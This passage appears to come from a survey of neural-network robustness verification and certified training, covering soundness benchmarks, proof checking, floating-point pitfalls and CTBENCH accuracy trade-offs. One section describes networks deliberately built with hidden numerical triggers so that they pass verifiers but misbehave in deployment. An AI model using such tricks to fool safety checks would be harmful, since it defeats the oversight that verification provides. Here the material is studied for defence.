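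Comparing verifiers cannot expose a false proof if they all miss the counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by training networks to be wrong at chosen inputs and robust almost everywhere else, so the counterexamples are known but an attack is unlikely to find them. They have to be hard to find because many verifiers attack first and never start their proof procedure if the attack succeeds. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. The competition used a version of the benchmark, and according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the property to be proved is false in every instance, so any claim of a proof probably reveals a bug. A verifier that passes may still make mistakes on other networks.

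### Proofs that another program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that proving a mature verifier has no bugs would be close to infeasible. The verifier can instead output a proof of each result, which a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can check.

For the hand-worked network at radius 0.6, such a proof is short: the inequalities h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h2 ≥ x1 − x2 and x1 ≥ 0.4, and the instruction to add the first two and twice the third. The sum is h1 + h2 ≥ 0.8, so the margin is at least 0.4. Finding the right inequalities and multipliers is the hard part, but the checker can confirm the proof without any record of how the verifier found them. After branch and bound, the proof needs a list like this for every piece, plus evidence that the pieces cover the whole ball.

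The checker then has to be trustworthy. Marabou, a complete verifier, has a built-in C++ checker that uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) proposes writing checkers in functional programming languages, which allow precise arithmetic and a formal proof that the checker is sound. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that work in this direction has produced the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

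Only a handful of verifiers produce proofs, according to *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025). The paper's verifier combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes proofs in Alethe, a standard format, so that an independent program can check them. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Proof size is another obstacle, since long searches produce long proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes facts that the verifier learned but the proof does not need. Its best method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, while adding 7% to 20% to verification time. The published certified accuracies for certified training still rely on the verifiers' answers, not on independently checked proofs.

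### Exact arithmetic and deployed hardware

Even a correct, checked proof is normally about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 gives 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1. The result depends on the order of operations, and a graphics processor that adds many numbers in parallel may change that order from run to run.

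An attacker can exploit this by adding the term 10(d − 1) to the margin of the small network, where d is the result of adding 2^24 and 1 and subtracting 2^24. In exact arithmetic d is 1, so the extra term is 0 and the proof of a margin of at least 0.4 still holds. In a single-precision deployment that adds the 1 first, d is 0 and the margin falls by 10 for every input. A verifier that computes in double precision would not detect this drop. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already used numerical error to find inputs that proved two verifiers unsound.

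Interval arithmetic can catch this version of the trick. If the verifier works in single precision, follows the same order of operations and always rounds its bounds outwards, it finds that d lies between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. But if it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets exactly 1 and accepts a network that fails in deployment. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that interval bounds cover the deployed result if the order of operations that gives the lowest or highest value is known. Otherwise the bounds may not cover it, and finding that order can be hard. The paper also describes networks built with hidden triggers that respond to the precision or order of operations in the deployment environment. Every verifier tested gave wrong results on these networks.

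Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because it only makes the proof more faithful to the theoretical network. Requiring a margin slightly above 0 would cover ordinary rounding errors, but not a trigger that can change the output by any amount.

These networks were built to deceive, and nothing suggests that certified training produces such triggers by accident. Rounding error can still affect ordinary networks close to a decision boundary. Szász and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which changing the order of additions was enough to create adversarial inputs. Attacks run on the deployed implementation can find such failures but cannot rule them out. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a possible way to get proofs that hold in deployment.

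## How much accuracy does certified training cost?

Networks trained to be provably robust make more mistakes on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a CNN7 network with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of unperturbed test images correctly. At radius 8/255, the same network trained with MTL-IBP, which adds the verified loss to the loss from an attack, classifies 54.28% correctly, and a verifier can certify 35.41% of the test images.

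These figures come from CTBENCH. Earlier papers often compared a new method with numbers copied from older papers, which had used other verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues trained the same network, CNN7, with every method in one code library, and tuned each method's settings on each benchmark for the highest certified accuracy. To certify the test images, they tried IBP and CROWN-IBP bounds first, then ran MN-BaB on the remaining images for up to 1,000 seconds each.

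Each cell of the table gives natural accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, in percent. For ordinary training, the benchmark includes only natural accuracy.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.50 / – / – | 99.50 / – / – | 91.27 / – / – | 91.27 / – / – | 47.96 / – / – |
| PGD | 99.47 / ≈0 / 98.97 | 99.43 / ≈0 / 93.83 | 88.67 / ≈0 / 72.41 | 78.71 / ≈0 / 35.93 | 46.78 / ≈0 / 33.16 |
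| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 / 98.27 | 98.54 / 93.80 / 94.30 | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 | 26.77 / 19.82 / 19.84 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 / 98.23 | 98.48 / 93.90 / 94.29 | 67.60 / 57.11 / 57.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 / 32.77 | 28.44 / 22.14 / 22.31 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 / 98.47 | 98.66 / 93.68 / 94.46 | 77.86 / 63.61 / 65.56 | 52.71 / 35.34 / 36.11 | 30.58 / 20.96 / 21.16 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 / 98.44 | 98.74 / 93.90 / 94.55 | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 | 35.97 / 27.73 / 28.49 |

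### Small on MNIST, large elsewhere

Compared with ordinary training, MTL-IBP lowers natural accuracy on MNIST by 0.3 points at radius 0.1 and by 0.8 points at 0.3. The drop is about 12 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it is 37 points. There, the MTL-IBP network misclassifies 4,572 of the 10,000 test images, and the ordinary network misclassifies 873.

PGD training makes a network resist attacks without making it easy to verify, so we can use it to split the accuracy loss into a part that comes with robustness and a part that comes with provability. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD training lowers natural accuracy by 12.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by another 24.4. The two drops are 2.6 and 9.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 1.2 and 10.8 points on Tiny ImageNet. The part that comes with provability is larger on all three benchmarks.

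The choice of certified method matters most at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP has 11 points more natural accuracy and 8 points more certified accuracy than IBP. At 8/255 it still has almost 6 points more natural accuracy, but the certified accuracies are nearly the same. Over three random seeds, certified accuracy averaged 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points.

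The accuracy that MTL-IBP and SABR preserve at 2/255 also depends on a strong verifier. The table compares the certified accuracy of the same networks under three verification methods.

| Training, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Natural | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
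| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

Someone who can run only fast bounds would do better with the IBP network, despite its lower natural accuracy. The MTL-IBP network becomes worthwhile with branch and bound, which takes much more computation for each image.

The "≈0" entries for PGD training are uncertain because they come from only ten test images per benchmark. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. De Palma's attack-trained teachers support the CIFAR-10 entries, but he certified 17.4% of 500 images for his Tiny ImageNet teacher. The true certified accuracy of the Tiny ImageNet network in CTBENCH may therefore be well above zero.

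### Accuracy under attack

Adversarially trained networks also tend to resist attacks better than networks from certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the PGD network is correct on 72.41% of images under attack and the MTL-IBP network on 67.69%. On Tiny ImageNet the figures are 33.16% and 28.49%.

At 8/255, EDAC, a newer adversarial training method that Mao and colleagues also tested, reached 42.48% accuracy under attack and 78.95% natural accuracy. Every certified network in the benchmark is far below it on both measures, though the certified networks look as strong as the PGD network. On MNIST at 0.3, the best certified network, trained with TAPS, reached 94.66% under attack, compared with 93.83% for PGD and 95.02% for EDAC. These comparisons are slightly uneven because the adversarially trained networks were tested with AutoAttack and the certified ones with PGD and the attack inside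 MN-BaB, but Mao and colleagues consider the two evaluations about equally strong.

Certified training can still help against attacks if it is tuned for that purpose. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, studied catastrophic overfitting, a failure that affects adversarial training with single-step attacks, which need much less computation than PGD. During training, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero, although the network still resists the single-step attack.

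In one experiment, an 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every input value by the full radius in one step, the network's robustness to stronger attacks collapsed about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding an interval bound propagation (IBP) term to the loss, as in MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP, prevented the collapse at both radii.

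A penalty called ForwAbs also prevented it. ForwAbs passes the input widths through a copy of the network that uses the absolute values of the weights and has no ReLUs, then penalises the width at the output. On the hand-worked network at radius 0.6, this gives a width of 4.8, compared with 4.4 from IBP, because ForwAbs includes the small part of each interval that the ReLU would cut off. ForwAbs takes one pass through the network, while IBP takes about two.

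The same techniques, combined with a stronger single-step attack that adds random noise first, gave better accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 24/255 than training with five-step PGD, and took less time. On shallower networks with longer training, pure IBP beat ten-step PGD at large CIFAR-10 radii.

These gains required choosing the weight on the IBP term for accuracy under attack. When De Palma and colleagues instead tuned Exp-IBP for tight bounds at 8/255, IBP certified almost 20% of the images, but accuracy under attack fell sharply. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on how training was tuned, and CTBENCH tuned it in favour of certified accuracy.

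### The whole range of trade-offs

CTBENCH reports one network per method and benchmark, although every method has settings that trade natural accuracy against certified accuracy. Two methods can look different only because their authors chose different balances, so Kaulen and colleagues compared Pareto fronts in their tuning study.

One network dominates another if its natural and certified accuracy are both at least as high and at least one is higher. The Pareto front consists of the networks that no other network dominates. For example, a network with 80.15% natural and 64.44% certified accuracy dominates one with 78.82% and 64.41%. The first network does not dominate a third with 79.87% and 64.54%, because the third has higher certified accuracy.

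Each method had 300 training runs per benchmark, divided among three random seeds. The automatic search fitted a statistical model that predicted natural and certified accuracy from the training settings, then tried the settings expected to extend the Pareto front most. It could change settings including the learning rate, warm-up length, training radius, attack strength and loss weights. To avoid useless extremes, it looked only for networks above certain minimum accuracies, such as 60% natural and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

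Fast bounds guided the search, but they imperfectly predicted what α,β-CROWN could prove when it later checked selected networks from the fronts for up to 1,000 seconds per image. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rankings of the networks from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order. The search may therefore have missed some good networks.

The table pairs each CTBENCH result with a comparable network that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

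| Benchmark | Method | CTBENCH | Network from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
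| | SABR | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% / 19.82% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% / 22.14% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58% / 20.96% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% / 27.73% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, improved a lot. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost 9 points of natural accuracy and 4 points of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. Recent work had stopped lowering κ gradually during the warm-up, but they found in their search that lowering it gradually helps. They also ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10, while CTBENCH used fusion, so the two results come from slightly different methods.

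The gains do not seem to come from different code. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings in their own library, the CIFAR-10 results were mostly close to the published ones. Settings other than the balance between attack and IBP loss also matter. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α, which sets this balance in MTL-IBP, and kept the other published settings. The full search matched the resulting front at 8/255 and could beat it at 2/255.

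At the small radii, SABR does better when natural accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP does better when certified accuracy matters more. On Tiny ImageNet, the SABR network in the table has 2.4 points higher natural accuracy than the MTL-IBP network and 3.3 points lower certified accuracy. The differences are much smaller on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

There was little progress at 8/255, where no method certifies much more than 35%. Kaulen and colleagues report that IBP and CROWN-IBP lead when natural accuracy has priority, but the individual networks they list don't show this. Their most naturally accurate CROWN-IBP example has 55.11% natural and 33.77% certified accuracy, and the SABR network in the table beats it on both measures. On MNIST at 0.3, all methods also performed nearly the same, and a well-tuned IBP network certified 94.00% of the images.

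Some of the differences in the table are within the noise. Each network on a front comes from a single training run, so a setting can appear there by luck. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen settings with three seeds, some no longer belonged on the front. They treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant.

### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, which they call clearly problematic. Among hundreds of networks, some will do well on those images by chance and be less accurate on new ones.

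The researchers set aside 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images for tuning and repeated the search. The new fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images. Part of the drop could instead come from having less training data, if the networks trained on only the remaining 80% of the images.

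### The price in computing time

The search for MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 237 hours on one GPU. Verifying the ten selected networks took 1,311 hours, more than five days per network. For SABR, verification took 1,585 hours.

Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours. The hours Kaulen and colleagues report amount to a six- to sevenfold saving, though they describe it as more than tenfold. The shorter limit recovered most of the networks on the front, but certified fewer images for each. On Tiny ImageNet they needed 250 seconds for a similar result, and the total for MTL-IBP fell only from 208 to 119 hours.

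They recommend using short time limits to choose between settings and long ones only for final results. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly, since longer time limits mainly add a few more certified images. Plain IBP compares better on verification time than on certified accuracy. Verifying its networks at 2/255 took 7 seconds per image on average, compared with 47 for MTL-IBP.

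### A report that adversarial training certifies better

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, June 2026) seems to contradict these results. It reports that IBP training works well on MNIST but gives "negligible certification performance" on CIFAR-10, where PGD training did far better. Deshmukh et al. attribute this to CIFAR-10's larger number of input values, which they expect to make interval bounds useless.

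Deshmukh and colleagues used recursive CIFAR-10 networks, which run the same few layers several times on each input. These networks have about 191,000 parameters, while CNN7 has over 10 million. The researchers trained with PGD at radius 8/255 and with IBP at 2/255, then tested at five radii from 0.001 to 0.008, or about 0.26/255 to 2/255. They drew 512 test images for each radius and allowed 60 seconds per image.

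| Training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 55% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| IBP at 2/255 | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| PGD at 8/255 | 94% | 90% | 80% | 67% | 58% |

The comparison favours PGD, which was trained with a radius about four times the largest test radius, while IBP's training radius was about equal to the largest test radius. The IBP network also did no better than the ordinary one, which suggests that its training failed to tighten the intervals. The networks had no batch normalisation, which Shi and colleagues had found to help interval training considerably, and repeated layers give the intervals more chances to grow.

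The figures are doubtful. Certified accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, so the PGD network would have to classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The much larger CNN7 reached 78.71% after PGD training at the same radius and 91.27% after ordinary training. The percentages in the table may therefore measure something else, such as the share of correct predictions that the verifier could prove robust. Deshmukh and colleagues give no natural accuracies, so readers cannot convert the figures to certified accuracy.

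Their MNIST results contain a clearer error. The share of images verified on the IBP network rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 77% at 0.06. A proof at 0.06 also holds at 0.01, so the share should not rise with the radius, apart from sampling error of a few points.

The general claim that IBP fails on CIFAR-10 conflicts with CTBENCH, where IBP training reached 55.99% certified accuracy at 2/255 on the same dataset. It also reached 19.82% on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many input values. The CTBENCH evidence is much stronger because it comes from the full test sets and includes natural accuracy. A verifier may still be able to prove a good deal about a small attack-trained network at radii well below the one used in training, but CTBENCH did not test that narrower case.

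### The best published figures

As of October 2026, the highest published certified accuracies for CNN7 appear to come from two 2026 papers. Melis and colleagues used AD-CERT, in which the network learns from an adversarially trained teacher, and Kaulen and colleagues tuned older methods.

| Benchmark | Natural, ordinary training | Highest certified | Natural accuracy of that network | Method and source |
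|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 98.53% | 99.25% | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 94.00% | 98.52% | IBP, Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 65.20% | 79.21% | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 35.84% | 53.69% | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 30.67% | 39.75% | MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues |

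On Tiny ImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network was trained without a teacher, yet its certified accuracy is about 2.5 points above AD-CERT's published 28.19%. Kaulen and colleagues did not include distillation in their search, so it is unclear how much distillation would add to a method tuned this thoroughly.

At 2/255, a user who values natural accuracy more might choose a SABR network from the search with 81.96% natural and 64.11% certified accuracy, giving up about one point of certified accuracy for almost three points of natural accuracy. There is less to choose from at 8/255. Shi and colleagues reached 34.97% certified accuracy with plain interval training in 2021, and new methods have added less than one point on this type of network in the five years since.

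## Where does the accuracy cost come from, and do larger networks remove it?

The hand-worked network shows one way interval training lowers natural accuracy. Its hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and IBP cannot prove it robust at the input (1, 0) and radius 0.6, because interval bounds don't capture the cancellation between the two x2 terms. If both x2 weights are set to 0, both hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1). Each neuron then lies between 0.4 and 1.6 over the ball, and IBP's lower bound on the margin m = h1 + h2 − 0.4 is 0.4, which equals the true worst case.

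The altered network's output no longer depends on x2. Suppose the input (0, 1) belongs to the same class as (1, 0). The original network classifies it correctly with a margin of 0.6, but the altered network gives it a margin of −0.4, an error on an unperturbed input. The table includes the intermediate network from the second section, whose x2 weights are ±0.25.

| x2 weights | IBP bound at (1, 0), radius 0.6 | Margin at (0, 1), unperturbed |
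|---|---|---|
| ±1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| ±0.25 | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

All three networks have the same true worst-case margin at (1, 0). Smaller x2 weights make the proof easier and leave the network with less information about its input.

### Propagation tightness

In their 2023 study of interval bounds, Mao and colleagues measured how much a network has adapted to intervals with a ratio that they call propagation tightness:

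tightness = width of the smallest interval that contains the true outputs / width of the IBP interval.

A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a tightness near 0 means that its bounds are almost all looseness. For a linear network, which has weight matrices but no activation functions, both widths have simple formulas. With two layers and an input radius of ε for every value, they are

true width = 2ε × (row sums of |W2 W1|)
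IBP width = 2ε × (row sums of |W2| |W1|).

The only difference is when the absolute value is taken. The true width multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel.

In a very small ball around (1, 0), both ReLUs of the hand-worked network are active, so the formulas apply. Multiplying the matrices gives coefficients of 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. Taking the absolute values of their entries before multiplying gives 2 and 2, so the tightness is 2/4 = 0.5. With x2 weights of ±0.25 it is 2/2.5 = 0.8, and with x2 weights of 0 it is 1.

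In a two-layer linear network, each input reaches each output along several paths, one through each hidden neuron, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues showed that IBP is exact for such a network, meaning its tightness is 1, if and only if no two paths between the same input and output contribute with opposite signs. The hand-worked network does not meet this condition because x2 reaches the margin with weight +1 through one neuron and −1 through the other.

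The rule restricts what the whole network can compute. Suppose no weight is 0, and consider the four paths from two inputs to two outputs through one hidden neuron. The product of their contributions is positive, since each weight occurs in it twice. If the contributions of all hidden neurons agree in sign for each input and output, the four corresponding entries of W2 W1 also have a positive product, so three of their signs determine the fourth. Such a network cannot compute both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 with exact intervals, because the signs +, +, + and − have a negative product. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free, which is 19 out of 100 when d is 10.

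This is why exact intervals act as strong regularisation. The rule does not depend on the images or their labels, yet it removes most of the functions that the network could otherwise have learned. A network can avoid this restriction by setting some weights to 0. It can compute the sum in one hidden neuron and the difference in another, and connect each neuron to only one output, but this takes more neurons.

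### How training changes tightness

Interval bounds are very loose before training. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs typically has size about √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. For two linear layers with random normal weights and n neurons between them, the tightness (the true width divided by the IBP width) is therefore about √(π / 2n), or 0.056 for 500 neurons. Tightness falls further with depth. For six layers with at least 500 neurons each, a bound derived by Mao and colleagues limits it to 0.0002 or less. The smaller starting weights that Shi and colleagues introduced do not improve the tightness, because they shrink both widths by the same factor.

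IBP training raises tightness. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks, assuming that a small change in the weights changes the IBP widths by a much larger percentage than the true widths. For ReLU networks, they measured tightness in a tiny ball around each input, where every ReLU stays either active or inactive. On a small MNIST network, this estimate differed from the exact value by at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05, and by 2.2% at 0.1.

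The table gives results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. COLT is an older method that attacks a relaxation of the hidden layers and uses no interval bounds. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Natural, 2/255 | Tightness | Certified | Natural, 8/255 | Tightness | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | – | 69.3% | 0.007 | – |
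| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Natural accuracy falls as tightness rises at both radii, but the tightness that gives the best certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255 the best certified result has a tightness of only 0.033, so a branch-and-bound verifier can certify images without tight intervals. At 8/255 the two methods with tightness above 0.9 certify the most images.

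Comparing different methods cannot show that tightness itself causes the loss of accuracy. Mao and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the size of SABR's box. As they shrank the box on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, tightness fell sharply while natural and certified accuracy both rose, until tightness dropped below 0.5 at a box of 0.4 times the full radius. They also found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box that IBP receives, and hardly on the radius to be verified.

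Mao and colleagues found the same pattern for CNN7 in the CTBENCH benchmark. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the ranking by certified accuracy was the exact reverse of the ranking by tightness. At the large radii, they found no clear relation, and networks with similar tightness had quite different certified accuracies.

Interval training switches off many neurons, which may also reduce accuracy, but this can't explain all of the loss. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the networks that Mao and colleagues trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than the IBP network but higher natural and certified accuracy.

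### What interval-provable networks can represent

Two groups of theorems seem to disagree about whether interval bounds limit what a network can do.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ above 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Wang and colleagues later showed that two hidden layers are enough.

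Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, studied a dataset of three numbers. The inputs −2 and 2 belong to the negative class, where the output must be below 0, and the input 0 belongs to the positive class. Opposite classes are 2 apart, so a network can be robust at every radius below 1. But they proved that no ReLU network of any size or shape lets interval analysis prove robustness at every radius below 1.

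The proof starts from the requirement that the output be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside. Since the output is continuous, it must be exactly 0 at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that whenever two inputs give the same output, the bounds from interval analysis on some smaller interval strictly between them include that output. The function 1 − |x|, computed as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), is an example. Its two neurons are the pair from the first section that are never both positive, but at radius 0.5 around x = 0 the intervals allow both to be 0.5 at once. The lower bound on the output is therefore 0, and certification fails, although the network is robust up to radius 1.

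A different network can do better. Choose a number c below 1 and let

f(x) = 1 − s ReLU(x − c) − s ReLU(−x − c), with s = 1 / (1 − c).

This function stays at 1 until |x| reaches c, then drops steeply to 0 at |x| = 1. IBP proves robustness at every radius below (1 + c)/2 for the input 0, and at every radius below 1 for the inputs −2 and 2. With c = 0.8 the limit at 0 is 0.9, and with c = 0.98 it is 0.99. So for each radius below 1 there is a network that interval analysis can certify, but no single network works for all of them, and the slope s grows without limit as the radius approaches 1. This agrees with the approximation theorem, because the target function is close to 0 near −1 and 1, where an error of δ, however small, can leave its sign undetermined.

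A second theorem by Mirman and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer. It considers points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating classes, and requires the output to be exactly 1 or −1 at each point. No such network can be provably robust at radius α on 2/α + 5 or more points (rounding 2/α up), which is 9 points at a radius of 0.5 and 25 at 0.1. The output has to turn at every point, and each turn needs a neuron that stays active on one side of it. Farther along the line, the slopes of these neurons cancel in the output, but their widths add up in the interval calculation. The limit applies only to provable robustness, since Mirman and colleagues also show how to construct a one-hidden-layer network that is robust, though not always provably, for any set of labelled points on a line. The approximation theorem is not subject to the limit because it allows more layers.

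There is only weak evidence for Mirman and colleagues' view that their results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem applies only when the radius comes arbitrarily close to half the distance between opposite classes. Two photographs of different objects nearly always differ by much more than 16/255 at some pixel, so the usual benchmark radii are far from this limit. People also recognise the perturbed images easily, so an accurate and robust function presumably exists, and the approximation theorem then implies that some interval-provable network is close to it. But the theorem does not put a practical limit on that network's size or show how to learn it from data. According to Mirman and colleagues, Wang and colleagues proved that converting an arbitrary network into an interval-provable one is NP-hard. The measured gap therefore seems to come from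 limited network size, limited data and the training procedure.

Tighter relaxations remove the three-point limit. For 1 − |x| on the interval from −r to r, CROWN's linear upper bounds on the two neurons are (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. They sum to r, so the output is at least 1 − r, which is positive for every radius below 1.

With two inputs, relaxing each neuron separately can give a loose bound. The larger of x1 and x2 equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the upper line of the relaxation gives a bound of (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which can reach 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that some simple functions of several inputs cannot be written as a ReLU network on which even the tightest single-neuron relaxation is always exact. Relaxations that treat groups of neurons together are also inexact for some networks, according to *On the Expressiveness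 of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2025). Adding well-chosen ReLUs that leave the network's function unchanged can make these relaxations exact, but this does not work for single-neuron relaxations. De Palma writes that networks trained with tighter relaxations have greater representational power, though their training losses are harder to optimise.

### Width, depth and computing time

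Adding one hidden neuron fixes the small network from the start of this section. The three hidden neurons compute ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2), and the margin is twice their sum minus 0.4. The network now reacts to x2, and IBP proves a margin of 0.4 at radius 0.6 around (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each neuron responds to one input in one direction, so the computation involves no cancellation.

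Mao and colleagues give a more general reason to expect that width helps. Compressing images into a narrow layer can widen boxes even when a later layer can restore every image exactly. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so suppose that CIFAR-10 images lie in a randomly oriented space of 50 dimensions inside the 3,072 input values. Compressing them to 50 neurons and restoring them loses nothing, but it makes the best possible box about 6 times as wide and the IBP box about 32 times as wide. A layer with as many neurons as inputs can pass the box through unchanged.

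Experiments with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are consistent with this. When Mao and colleagues increased the depth from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. Tightness rose again beyond 7 layers, which suggests that training had to restrict the weights more severely to keep the intervals from growing too wide. When they widened CNN7 from half to 16 times its standard width, the certified share kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

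The gains on test images are small. The table compares CNN7 at standard width with a version four times as wide on MNIST and twice as wide on the other datasets. Each cell gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Benchmark | Method | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 97.44% / 93.26% | 97.66% / 93.35% |
| | SABR | 98.82% / 93.38% | 98.48% / 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
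| | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% / 19.46% | 25.40% / 19.92% |
| | SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

Mao and colleagues write that extra width improved certified accuracy in all settings, but with IBP at 8/255 it fell by 0.2 points. They point out that the gains are about as large as those from several years of new training methods. But the gains are small compared with the loss in natural accuracy. At 2/255, even the wider networks have natural accuracy more than 10 points below that of an ordinary CNN7.

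A larger network also tends to fail on the same images as a smaller one. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the CTBENCH study by Mao and colleagues compared CNN7 with the smaller, five-layer CNN5. With IBP training, the verifier failed to certify 771 test images on CNN5 and 620 on CNN7. Of those 620 images, 526 also failed on CNN5. If the failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 48. The pattern was the same for SABR and MTL-IBP.

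Researchers have trained deeper networks, but the usual test network is still CNN7, which is small by current standards.

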